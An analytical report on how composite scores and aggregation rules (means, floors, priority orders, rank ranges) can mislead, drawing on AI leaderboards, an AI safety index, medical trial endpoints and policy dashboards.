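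Dawes does describe one case that involved values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the options. The policymakers named three goals: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. They could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones. The city adopted the bullet with the highest score, which was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them.

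Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights, but the new bullet dominated the old one, so any positive weights would have favored the switch. The weights mattered only for the choice among the eight bullets that no other bullet dominated. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect gave avoiding harm about two thirds of the total weight. Everyone accepted the result, which shows that the compromise was workable but not that the weights were correct.

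### One fragile leaderboard and one stable one

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged each of 4,576 models' scores on six benchmarks. They drew 10,000 random sets of benchmark weights and recorded how often the top model changed.

| How far the weights strayed from equal | Typical weight of a benchmark | Draws with a new leader |
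|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 17%, give or take 5 points | 12% |
| Moderately | 17%, give or take 7 points | 19% |
| Widely (all sets of weights equally likely) | 17%, give or take 14 points | 38% |

With the widest range, 23 different models reached first place. The usual leader ranked 441st on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. That is still in the top 10%, and a good all-round model can have the highest average without leading on any single component. But someone who chose it for mathematics because of its overall rank would pass over 440 models that did better on MATH.

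By contrast, the ranking in *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) hardly changed when the composite score was calculated differently. The researchers gave 13 models 800 financial questions and access to 247 data tools, then averaged nine metrics, including whether a model chose the right tools, avoided wasted steps and answered correctly. They tried dropping each metric in turn, weighting the four groups of metrics equally, and replacing the mean with the median. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It never fell below 0.974, which with 13 models means that one of the 78 pairs changed order.

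Part of the difference comes from what each study changed and what it counted. Dropping one of nine metrics raises the weight of each of the others only from 11% to 12.5%, a much smaller change than drawing new weights for every metric. Sha and Zhao also tried dropping one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which ranked the models almost the same way as another benchmark they kept. Tau was 0.946, so fewer than 3% of pairs changed places, yet the leader fell to fourth and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. A ranking can be stable overall but unreliable about which model comes first, especially when thousands of models have similar scores.

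Whether rankings reverse also depends on the gaps between models' scores. FinTrace's scores range from 0.412 to 0.788 across only 13 models. The leader, Claude Opus 4.6, is at least as good as the runner-up, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on all nine metrics, so no positive weights could reverse their order. Only models with nearly equal scores change places. For example, Kimi 2.5 leads a large Qwen model by 0.643 to 0.639, but falls behind it when the metric for wasted steps is removed.

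Finally, most of FinTrace's metrics agree. The exceptions are the two efficiency metrics, on which the smallest Qwen model gets full marks because it hardly uses the tools. It still ranks last overall because it has the lowest score on each of the other seven. Some of the agreement may arise because Cao and colleagues used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge six of the nine metrics. But when a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the models, only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places.

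A stable ranking can still be wrong for a particular user. GPT-5.4, which ranked third, scored highest for the factual correctness of its final answers, with 3.00 out of 5 against 2.65 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the other eight metrics were weighted equally, correctness would need 48% of the total weight for GPT-5.4 to overtake Claude Opus 4.6. None of Cao and colleagues' tests gave correctness nearly that much weight, but a bank that wants correct answers might consider it reasonable.

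### How far two conflicting scores can share a composite

Sha and Zhao prove a limit on what any composite can do when two of its parts conflict. If two scores have a correlation of ρ, a composite's correlations with them add up to at most √(2 + 2ρ). The smaller of the two therefore cannot exceed

√[(1 + ρ) / 2]

When two scores have a correlation of 0.96, a composite can have a correlation of up to 0.99 with both, so almost nothing is lost. In a set of 188 mostly well-known models, however, MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, had a correlation of −0.64, so no composite can have a correlation above 0.42 with both.

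Across all 4,576 models, the same two benchmarks had a correlation of about +0.5, largely because bigger models tend to do better at everything. Among models of similar size, the two conflicted, with a correlation of −0.68 for those with 14 to 35 billion parameters. A composite may therefore be a fair guide to whether to move to a much larger model, but a poor way to choose between two of the same size.

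Values can conflict just as strongly. For the earlier benchmarks on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the limit is also about 0.4.

But developers sometimes rank similarly on different alignment measures. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested models from several developers for 14 faults, such as flattery, overconfidence and false balance. The five developers with results for every fault ranked in a fairly consistent order, with an average rank correlation of about 0.49 between pairs of faults. Anthropic had the best or second-best average on 13 of the 14. On three measures of political or social leanings, which had no correct answers, the developers' order was no more consistent than chance.

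The choice of weights would matter fairly little in an average of those 14 faults, partly because several are forms of flattery, false balance appears twice, and none penalises a model for refusing harmless requests, which is where the sharpest conflict would be expected. An average across a developer's models can also hide a good one. One of Meta's models showed less false balance than any of Anthropic's, although Meta's average was the worst of the five.

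### Recomputing the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades nine companies in six domains. Readers can use the published letter grades to check whether another formula would have changed the result. On the institute's scale, A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts about 0.3. The grades below cover, in order, risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

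| Company | Domain grades | Published score | Mean of letters | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, B−, B−, D+, B, B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | C+, C, C+, D+, C, B− | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | C+, C, C, D, C−, B− | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | D+, D−, C−, F, D+, D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | F, C−, D−, F, F, D | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |
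| Alibaba Cloud | F, C−, D−, F, D−, D | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | D−, F, D, F, F, D | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F, D−, F, F, F, D− | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F, F, F, F, F, D− | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

The top three companies keep the same order under the mean and the geometric mean, and the minimum changes that order only by tying Anthropic with OpenAI. Six of the nine companies score zero under both the geometric mean and the minimum, because a single F reduces the whole score to zero. Meta, which passed five domains, therefore ties with Mistral, which passed one.

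This collapse happens only because an F is scored as 0. The institute averages the reviewers' grades and seems to round the results down to a letter, since xAI's overall 0.65 counts as an F although a D− is worth 0.7. An F in a domain could therefore stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. If it stood for 0.35, the geometric mean would be 0.99 for Meta, 0.68 for Alibaba, 0.61 for Z.ai and 0.39 for Mistral. Any other value between 0 and 0.7 gives the same order, as does the arithmetic mean of the letter grades.

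Only Z.ai and Alibaba swap places under the mean. Alibaba's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are better in governance, yet the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.88 to 0.87. This need not be a mistake, because Z.ai could have had higher marks within the same letters. But the order of fifth and sixth place depends on differences that readers can't see.

Otherwise the ranking is robust to changes in the weights. In 31 of the 36 pairs of companies, one company's letter grades are at least as high as the other's in every domain and higher in at least one, so different weights could reverse only the remaining five pairs. For example, Alibaba would overtake Meta if current harms had more than 39% of the weight and the other domains shared the rest equally.

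The domains may agree so well partly because a company that publishes little is likely to get low grades in several of them at once. The institute relies mainly on public information, supplemented by a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer, and it acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. Because the domains agree, the ranking depends little on how they are weighted, but the agreement is weaker evidence that the companies at the bottom have worse practices in each domain.

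A composite score can also rank companies correctly but mislead readers about how well they did. Anthropic came first with an overall C+, but that grade is an average of six, including a D+ for existential safety, where no company did better. A reader who saw only the overall grades wouldn't know how badly the top company did on the most extreme risks.

### What happened when doctors combined death with milder events

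Medicine has the best evidence on how often composites mislead. A *composite endpoint* counts the patients in a trial who have any of several events, such as death, a heart attack or a hospital admission. Combining events gives researchers more to count, so a trial needs fewer patients. But a death counts the same as an admission, and the most common event has the most influence on the result.

*Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 114 heart trials published in six leading journals in 2002 and 2003. Eleven doctors sorted the events in the trials' composite end points by how much they matter to patients. The review then pooled the treatments' effects on each group of events.

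| Importance to patients | Example | Trials | Average reduction in risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | – | 93 | 8% | 4% to 13% |
| Critical | Large heart attack | 11 | 7% | −38% to 38% |
| Major | Non-fatal heart attack | 70 | 15% | 6% to 23% |
| Moderate | Admission for chest pain | 46 | 25% | 16% to 33% |
| Minor | Chest pain without details | 9 | 33% | 7% to 51% |

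Treatments had the largest effects on the least important events, which were also more common. In the control groups, the median rate was 12.3% for moderate events and between 3.3% and 3.7% for the three most serious kinds.

Suppose a trial combines deaths, at a rate of 3.5%, with moderate events such as hospital admission, at 12.3%, and no patient has both. If the treatment has the average effect on each, deaths fall to 3.2% and moderate events to 9.2%. The composite falls from 15.8% to 12.4%, so the researchers could truthfully report that the treatment cut "death or hospital admission" by 21%. But deaths fall by only 8% and make up about one in twelve of the events prevented.

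Of the 84 trials with enough data, 54% combined events that differed substantially both in importance and in how well the treatment worked on them. Some of those differences in effect must be due to chance, because deaths were rare and estimates based on rare events are imprecise. Chance is less likely to explain the pattern in the pooled figures, where the reduction generally grows as the events become less serious.

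A difference between components does no harm if the report explains it. In *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) checked whether the reports of 40 trials from 2008, most of them also about the heart, did so. The components were not of similar importance in 28 of the trials, 20 of which combined death with hospital admission. Only one trial gave a good reason for its choice of components.

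Sixteen of the trials found a statistically significant effect on the composite. According to Cordoba and colleagues, the conclusion in the abstract wrongly implied in 11 of these trials that the effect also applied to the most important component. The errors were in the interpretation of the composites, not their calculation. Eleven out of 16 is the closest thing in the literature to an error rate for composites, but the sample is small and the trials are now old.

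An earlier review, *Composite Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (2003), warned about this habit. Only 19 of the trials it covered (11%) showed a significant effect on both the composite and deaths.

Statisticians have also tried to fix the formula. In 2012, Stuart Pocock and colleagues proposed the *win ratio*, which ranks events by importance. It compares every treated patient with every untreated one, first on death. If that doesn't determine a winner, it compares them on the next event, such as hospital admission. The result is the number of comparisons the treated patients win divided by the number they lose.

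This corrects a real fault in the usual method, which counts only each patient's first event, so that an admission in March can hide a death in June. But putting death first does not guarantee that it decides the result. Consider an invented trial with 100 patients in each group, leaving out the timing of events:

| | Died | Admitted, survived | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 7 | 10 | 83 |
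| Untreated | 5 | 20 | 75 |

On death, the treated patients win 93 × 5 = 465 comparisons and lose 7 × 95 = 665. Among pairs in which both patients survived, they win 83 × 20 = 1,660 on admissions and lose 10 × 75 = 750. The win ratio is 2,125 / 1,415 = 1.5, which favors the treatment even though it raised deaths from five to seven. Most pairs tie on death, so admissions decide about two thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties. The ordinary composite also favors the treatment, with 17 events against 25 in the control group.

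AI evaluations can mislead in the same way when they count failures of different severity together. If a developer halves the number of rude answers but leaves the rare dangerous ones unchanged, the total number of "harmful answers" may fall by almost half. Most of the safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review did not distinguish between levels of severity, so they could not show that the dangerous answers remained.

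### Similar averages, different worst cases

Averaging across cases can hide severe failures even on a single dimension. Suppose one version of the aid agency's software pays every family a day late, while another pays 1% of families 100 days late and the rest on time. The average delay is one day in both versions, but in the worst 1% of cases it is one day in the first version and 100 days in the second.

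Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, looked for such differences in 11 language models. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, rated the answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical faults and factual unreliability, on scales from 0 to 1. The first two judges were also among the 11 models tested, so they rated their own answers too. The combined harm of an answer is

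H = 1 − (1 − bias)(1 − unfairness)(1 − ethical fault)(1 − unreliability)

Abhishek and colleagues then convert each harm score H to −log(1 − H), so that harms of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become about 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6. They report each model's average over all prompts and over the worst 5% (about 45 prompts). The last column, which this report adds, shows the share of each model's total harm that comes from those worst prompts.

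| Model | Average harm | Average over the worst 5% | Share of harm from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 35% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro but does worse on its worst prompts. An evaluator who cares most about severe failures would reverse their order. But the worst-case gap is only 8%, and the bootstrap tests could not distinguish every pair of adjacently ranked models, so this reversal may be noise.

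It is also the only reversal among the 55 pairs of models, so the average was a good guide to how these models rank on their worst cases. Abhishek and colleagues write that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in their worst cases, but their published figures for the 11 models contain no such pair. The highest average is almost 14 times the lowest, while the highest worst-case figure is five times the lowest.

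The average was a poorer guide to how the harm was distributed. More than half of the total harm from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model, came from about 45 prompts, compared with a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of Claude's answers did little harm and a few did a lot, so its average describes its typical behaviour least well of all the models.

Even the score for the worst cases is a composite that can hide differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro score nearly the same on their worst prompts, 3.78 and 3.87, but factual unreliability accounts for 33% of the Claude model's score and 18% of the Gemini model's, while bias accounts for 26% and 35%. A model that refuses to answer could also score low on every part, since SHARP measures how much harm an answer does and not whether it helps.

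## What should be reported beside or instead of one score?

An evaluator can publish the dimension scores without combining them, rule out some policies before ranking the rest, or show how the ranking changes under other formulas. Each option still requires someone to make a judgement. The table applies five such options to policies A, B and C, whose ranking depends on whether the evaluator uses the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean or the minimum.

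| What to report | Result for A, B and C | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| All dimension scores | Nine numbers, no ranking | How much each dimension matters |
| Undominated policies | All three | Which dimensions to include, and which policy to pick |
| A floor of 0.4 on every dimension | A fails, with 0.25 for fairness | Where to put the floor, and how to rank B and C |
| Strict priority, fairness first | C, B, A | Which dimension comes first, and how small a lead counts |
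| Range of ranks under the three rules | A 1–3, B 1–3, C 1–2 | Which rules and weights are defensible |

### Separate scores

Anyone who has the dimension scores can calculate a composite, but nobody can recover the dimension scores from the composite alone. For example, an arithmetic mean of 0.70 could come from policy A or from a policy that scores 0.70 on every dimension. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that an AI evaluation should preserve as much detail as its later uses will need. Reynolds would also label each claim as supported, defeated by evidence, or unresolved because the evidence is missing or imprecise. An "unresolved" label would have prevented the earlier case in which a missing harm rate counted as no harm.

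It isn't obvious how finely to divide the scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) found that HarmBench, which the earlier analysis of eight safety benchmarks treated as one score, mixes behaviours whose scores do not rise and fall together. Two models can get the same overall score with very different strengths, and the copyright questions were the clearest example. The paper recommends keeping the behaviours separate. Its evidence rules out a single dimension but does not establish how many there are, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a separate dimension.

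Readers can shorten a table of scores without using weights by crossing out every dominated policy, which leaves the *Pareto frontier*. In the earlier comparison of 20 language models on fairness and efficiency, this left only five. But this eliminates fewer policies as the number of dimensions grows. If scores on different dimensions are unrelated, an average of 3.6 out of 20 policies remain with two dimensions, 7.3 with three and 16.5 with six.

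The frontier also doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. A policy that is slightly better than its rivals on fairness and far worse on everything else stays on it. Adding a dimension never removes a policy from the frontier unless two policies have tied scores, so a developer with a weak system has a reason to propose a new dimension on which that system does well.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum score that a policy must reach on a dimension, however well it does elsewhere. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted arithmetic mean cannot guarantee a floor. Suppose one system scores 0 on a critical dimension and 1 on all the others, while another scores b on everything. If the critical dimension has weight w, the first system's composite is 1 − w, so it ranks higher whenever b is below 1 − w. With three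 equal weights, the first system could score 0 on harm avoidance and still beat a system that scores 0.65 on everything. The paper therefore recommends using a composite only to rank systems that have already met the requirements.

*InvisibleBench* (2025), which tests AI for caregiving relationships, has a floor of this kind. Safety has a weight of 20%, so the worst possible safety score would take 20 points out of 100 off an ordinary weighted sum, but under this rule any one violation on a list of automatic failures sets the total to 0. The rule also sets every dimension score to 0, which hides what went wrong and what the system did well. Marking the failure and leaving the other scores in place would avoid this.

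*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* recommends ranking a failed policy last instead of removing it. Removal could tempt someone to fail on purpose, since a removed policy can't come last. The review also recommends that evaluators publish every threshold along with the results without it. The aid agency would then report that A has the highest arithmetic mean without a floor and C has the highest with a floor of 0.4.

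The level of the floor can determine the winner. Under the arithmetic mean, A comes first with any floor up to 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.50, A fails and C wins. Between 0.50 and 0.65, C fails on harm avoidance and only B qualifies. Above 0.65, none of them qualifies. On the agency's scales, a floor of 0.4 means at least $700,000 a month in benefits, at most 60 wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 households and a Gini coefficient of at most 0.6. Someone who started from those three limits would have no reason to treat them as equally strict.

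### Limits on risk

A floor can also apply to the chance of a bad outcome. *Admissibility Alignment* admits a policy only if both its probability of breaking a constraint and its average loss in the worst cases are low enough. It then compares the admitted policies by expected utility. As the first section noted, its two simulated policies had nearly equal expected utilities but broke the constraint at very different rates.

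In the example, each run has 20 steps. Conditions start normal and have a 2% chance of turning bad at each step, after which they stay bad. An aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step and a cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per bad step, and the aggressive policy loses another 10 when conditions turn bad. A run breaks the constraint if its total is −40 or lower.

The cautious policy reaches −40 only if conditions are bad from the first step, which has a probability of 2%. The aggressive policy gets there if they turn bad within the first four steps, with a probability of

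1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

*Admissibility Alignment* rejects the aggressive policy without giving a numerical limit, but any limit between the two policies' violation rates would have the same effect. The limit does not change the decision here, because the cautious policy also has the higher expected utility. It would change the decision if the aggressive policy earned 1.25 per normal step. The aggressive policy's expected utility would then be about 9.6, compared with 8.87 for the cautious policy, but it would still break the constraint 7.8% of the time.

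A small change in a limit can also change which policies pass. If a violation meant a total of −41 or lower, the cautious policy could never commit one, because its worst possible total is −40. *Admissibility Alignment* calls such thresholds "institutional decisions" and recommends testing the effect of small changes in them.

### Why a floor acts as an extra weight

It may seem that floors avoid the problem of choosing weights. But *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that, under certain conditions, a floor has the same effect as a weight. The paper looks for the model that maximises total welfare while keeping each person above a minimum. The solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, in which a person whose original weight was w has a weight of

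w + η

The extra weight, η, can be positive only for people whom the solution leaves exactly at their minimum, and it is zero for everyone else.

The same reasoning applies to dimensions. In the earlier example with diminishing returns, a share x of the effort produces a welfare score of √x and a fairness score of √(1 − x). The evaluator gives each score a weight of 1, then adds a floor for fairness.

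| Fairness floor | Best welfare | Best fairness | Fairness weight that gives the same result without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or lower | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 2.06 |

Raising the fairness floor by 0.01 lowers welfare by 0.013 when the floor is at 0.8, and by 0.021 when it is at 0.9. An evaluator who insists on 0.9 therefore values fairness about twice as much as welfare at that point, perhaps without realising it.

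In the paper's test on 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, average welfare fell as the minimum rose. The theory also implies that each further increase of the same size in the minimum reduces total welfare by at least as much as the one before.

The floor can be zero harm, which means nobody is worse off than if the model had chosen between the answers at random. It can also be a maximum loss, set as a share of what each person could have gained, or the highest minimum that everyone can have at once. The paper leaves open who should choose the floor, and notes that standard training on human feedback already makes a similar choice implicitly, through who labels the answers.

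The equivalence holds only if the attainable results form a convex set, without the dents described in the section on training. In that section's example, no weighted sum ever picked the balanced policy, M, which scored 0.45 on both dimensions. A floor of 0.4 rules out every policy except M. A floor can therefore select a balanced policy when weights can't, although someone still has to justify setting it at 0.4.

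### Strict priority orders

Some values may seem too important to trade for any amount of another. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks moral norms in strict order and scores AI agents on 98 simulated dilemmas based on the trolley problem. In one, an agent can let a runaway trolley kill five people, divert it towards three, or push one person in front of it.

The score is a weighted arithmetic mean with extreme weights. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and the weight of every other norm is

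(sum of all lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference that counts. With β = 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1, and three have weights of 20,200, 200 and 1.

Suppose the aid agency uses these weights and puts fairness first, harm avoidance second and welfare third. Lowering the Gini coefficient by 0.01 adds 202 to the weighted sum, while raising both of the other scores from 0 to 1 adds only 201. So the agency would turn down an extra $500,000 a month in benefits, and accept 100 more wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 households, for a barely noticeable improvement in equality. Among the three policies, C wins if fairness comes first, and A wins if welfare or harm avoidance does. B never wins, because no two policies tie on any dimension, so the lower priorities never affect which policy wins.

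Noise makes this worse. By default, *MoralityGym* estimates how well an agent follows a norm from 100 simulated episodes. If the agent follows it 90% of the time, the standard error is three percentage points, yet a difference of one point is supposed to outweigh everything ranked below that norm.

The overall score also barely reflects performance on the lower norms. With two norms, an agent that fully satisfies the higher one and completely fails the other gets 200/201, or 0.995. Rosen and colleagues found that the two training methods that did best on the highest norms often did so by sacrificing lower ones. In one set of tests, the agents were almost perfect at protecting humans and animals but did badly at avoiding harm to themselves. Under a priority order, this sacrifice is required if the norms actually conflict, but the overall score doesn't show whether it was necessary. Rosen and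 colleagues also acknowledge that a strict order can't represent two norms of equal force.

A milder version combines priorities with a floor. The agency could require a fairness score of at least 0.4 and then choose the least harmful of the remaining policies. This would select B, while taking the arithmetic mean after applying the same floor selects C.

### Four checks on a composite

The wellbeing review proposes that evaluators who publish a composite score state how much a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another, compare their aggregation rule with other generalised means, test it on a balanced and an uneven profile, and report a range of ranks.

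Of the three rules applied to A, B and C, the arithmetic mean is what the review calls fully compensatory, the geometric mean is partially compensatory and the minimum is non-compensatory.

The comparison of generalised means keeps the weights fixed and varies the exponent. With equal weights, the ten settings used in the review put the agency's policies in four of the six possible orders:

| Exponent | Order |
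|---|---|
| 1, 0.75 | A, C, B |
| 0.5 | C, A, B |
| 0.25, 0 | C, B, A |
| −0.5, −1, −2, −5, minimum | B, C, A |

The arithmetic mean and the minimum give opposite rankings, so their rank correlation is −1. In the review's test on ten fictitious countries, the correlation was 0.88 and no country moved more than two places. Averaging the composites over exponents from −1 to 1, as Fourati did for general intelligence, would put C ahead of B by 0.654 to 0.650 and hide the reversals.

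This check also shows that stating a rule's class is not enough to tell readers how it treats a very low score. Specialists call the pairwise rule that Munda and Nardo recommend non-compensatory, yet it ranks the policies A, C, B, the same order as the arithmetic mean. Similarly, two pairwise rules in the review had a correlation of 0.95 with the arithmetic mean and only 0.76 with the minimum. They placed one country sixth out of ten although it was the worst on both environmental measures.

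For the third check, the evaluator compares a balanced and an uneven profile with the same arithmetic mean, and reports the uneven profile's score as a percentage of the balanced one's. Policy A, whose mean is 0.70, can serve as the uneven profile, and a policy that scores 0.70 on everything can serve as the balanced one. Policy A's score is then 100% of the balanced policy's under the arithmetic mean, 85% under the geometric mean, 70% under the harmonic mean and 36% under the minimum.

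The review's own uneven profile contains zeros, so the last three of those rules all keep 0% and look equally strict. A profile without zeros is more informative. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts, as the review warns. For example, adding 1 to every score would raise the geometric mean's figure from 85% to 98%.

The last check is to report the range of ranks each policy gets under all defensible methods, weights, scales and thresholds. Policy C looks like the safest choice because it is never last under the three equal-weight rules, ranks first or second at all ten exponents, and ranks joint second or better under the arithmetic mean if every dimension has a weight of at least 0.30.

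But changing the exponent and the weight together can put C last. With an exponent of 0.75 and a weight of 0.40 on harm avoidance, A scores 0.699, B 0.650 and C 0.647. An evaluator who varies one choice at a time may therefore report ranges that are too narrow.

Ranges can also be too wide if they include rules that nobody would defend. Across all 17 methods in the review's test, the country with the worst environmental results ranked anywhere from first to tenth. Without the two methods that derive weights from the data, it ranked sixth to tenth. It came first only under a method that gave the environmental measures negative weights.

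The review suggests that if the ranges are narrow, an evaluator can use the simplest transparent rule and publish the check with it. If they are wide, the evaluator should report ranges or groups, explain the values behind the chosen rule and show the score on each dimension. The agency's ranges are about as wide as three policies allow, so it should not publish a single ranking on its own.

### Rank ranges on real leaderboards

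Some AI rankings pass this check easily. *StoreBench* (2026) scores AI agents that run an online shop on business results, reliability and continuity, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. It also ranks the seven models with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and by business results alone. Only GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash change places. The published averages imply that the models rank in almost the same order on reliability as on business results, so even quite different weights would change the ranking little.

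Other rankings are stable only at the top. *Omni2Web* (2026) tests how well models build websites from video and sound. The researchers recalculated the rankings with 156 combinations of settings, including different weights and penalties for damaging parts of a site that should have stayed the same. The leaders on two of the three tracks never changed, but on one of these tracks a small Qwen model rose from thirteenth to fifth. A reader could therefore rely on the published order to choose between the top models, but not to choose a small one.

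Individual items can move a long way even when two rankings are highly correlated. *ABAQUS* (2026) scores 8,168 languages on the data and tools available for them, and 3,609 of them get zero whatever the weights. When the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of weights, the overall order of the other 4,559 hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.94. Yet the middle 90% of a typical language's ranks spanned 514 places. Broad groups were much steadier, with between 68% and 76% of all 8,168 languages scoring below 10 whichever weights the researchers used. It would therefore be safer to report that a language is poorly resourced than that it ranks 2,000th.

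*ReLE* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese language models, calculates the largest change in each model's rank across a set of valid weightings, such as ones that favour reasoning or professional knowledge. This adds only one column to a leaderboard, but it doesn't show which weights cause the change, so readers who know what they want from a model would still need the dimension scores.

### Dashboards and headline numbers

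The United Nations is debating this question as it looks for measures of progress to use alongside GDP. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026) proposed a *dashboard*, a set of 31 separate indicators on subjects such as health, inequality and the environment. It also recommended developing a few headline numbers, but its members could not agree on any.

The group rightly points out that when one indicator improves and another gets worse, a dashboard doesn't show whether the country is better off overall. A headline number does, and its authors have to state how they weigh the dimensions in order to build it. The group considered adjusting household income up when inequality is below a fixed reference level and down when it is above. That requires deciding how much income a society should give up for more equality, and the group accepts that there is no agreed answer.

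According to the UN (2026), a paper that drew on more than 160 submissions found in September that views were still divided, with some wanting no headline number, some a few and others a single index. Bizikova and Adhikari describe the same split in articles about the group's report. Some authors think only a composite can compete with GDP's simplicity, while others think reducing wellbeing to one figure would defeat the purpose of replacing GDP.

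Defenders of composite scores argue, with good reason, that somebody has to choose. An agency that can deploy only one of three candidate systems must still decide how much fairness is worth, even if it has a table of nine scores. If it publishes only the table, it will still weigh the scores against each other somehow, and nobody outside the agency will know how.

A dashboard has implicit weights too. Of the 31 indicators, 14 concern current wellbeing and 6 concern equity and inclusion. A journalist who counts how many have improved gives the first group 45% of the weight and the second 19%, although the experts never proposed those weights.

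Critics of composites reply that the weights hide trade-offs from the people who use the number. Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, answers this by stating the trade-off as a formula, publishing the components beside the composite and testing other weightings. Shin's index of national capacity multiplies population by human capital and by

1 + A × C

where A measures a country's opportunity to use AI and C measures its regulation and ethics. A reader can work out the exchange rate from this. If A is 0.8 and C is 0.4, a loss of 0.01 on C takes a gain of about 0.02 on A to offset.

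Shin also reports that the data for 144 countries do not support a real interaction between A and C, and describes the multiplication as a planning rule rather than a causal finding. Readers who reject the rule can use the separate components. Shin's results held up under 27 alternative rules.

The aid agency could publish its rate in one sentence: under the equally weighted arithmetic mean, $50,000 a month in benefits counts the same as ten fewer wrongful cut-offs per 1,000 households, or a Gini coefficient 0.1 lower. Families and officials could then object to the rate. With a geometric mean, the agency would have to state a separate rate for each policy, because the rate changes with the scores. This is a practical reason to combine an arithmetic mean with explicit floors, at least when the audience is the public.

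Whether the composite or the dimension scores should come first depends on who makes the decision. When one body chooses a system for everybody, as the agency does, it has to choose a trade-off, and a composite with a published exchange rate makes it accountable for that choice. A public leaderboard serves thousands of users who want different things from a model. Dimension scores suit it better because they leave the weighting to each user, and a website could let users enter their own weights.
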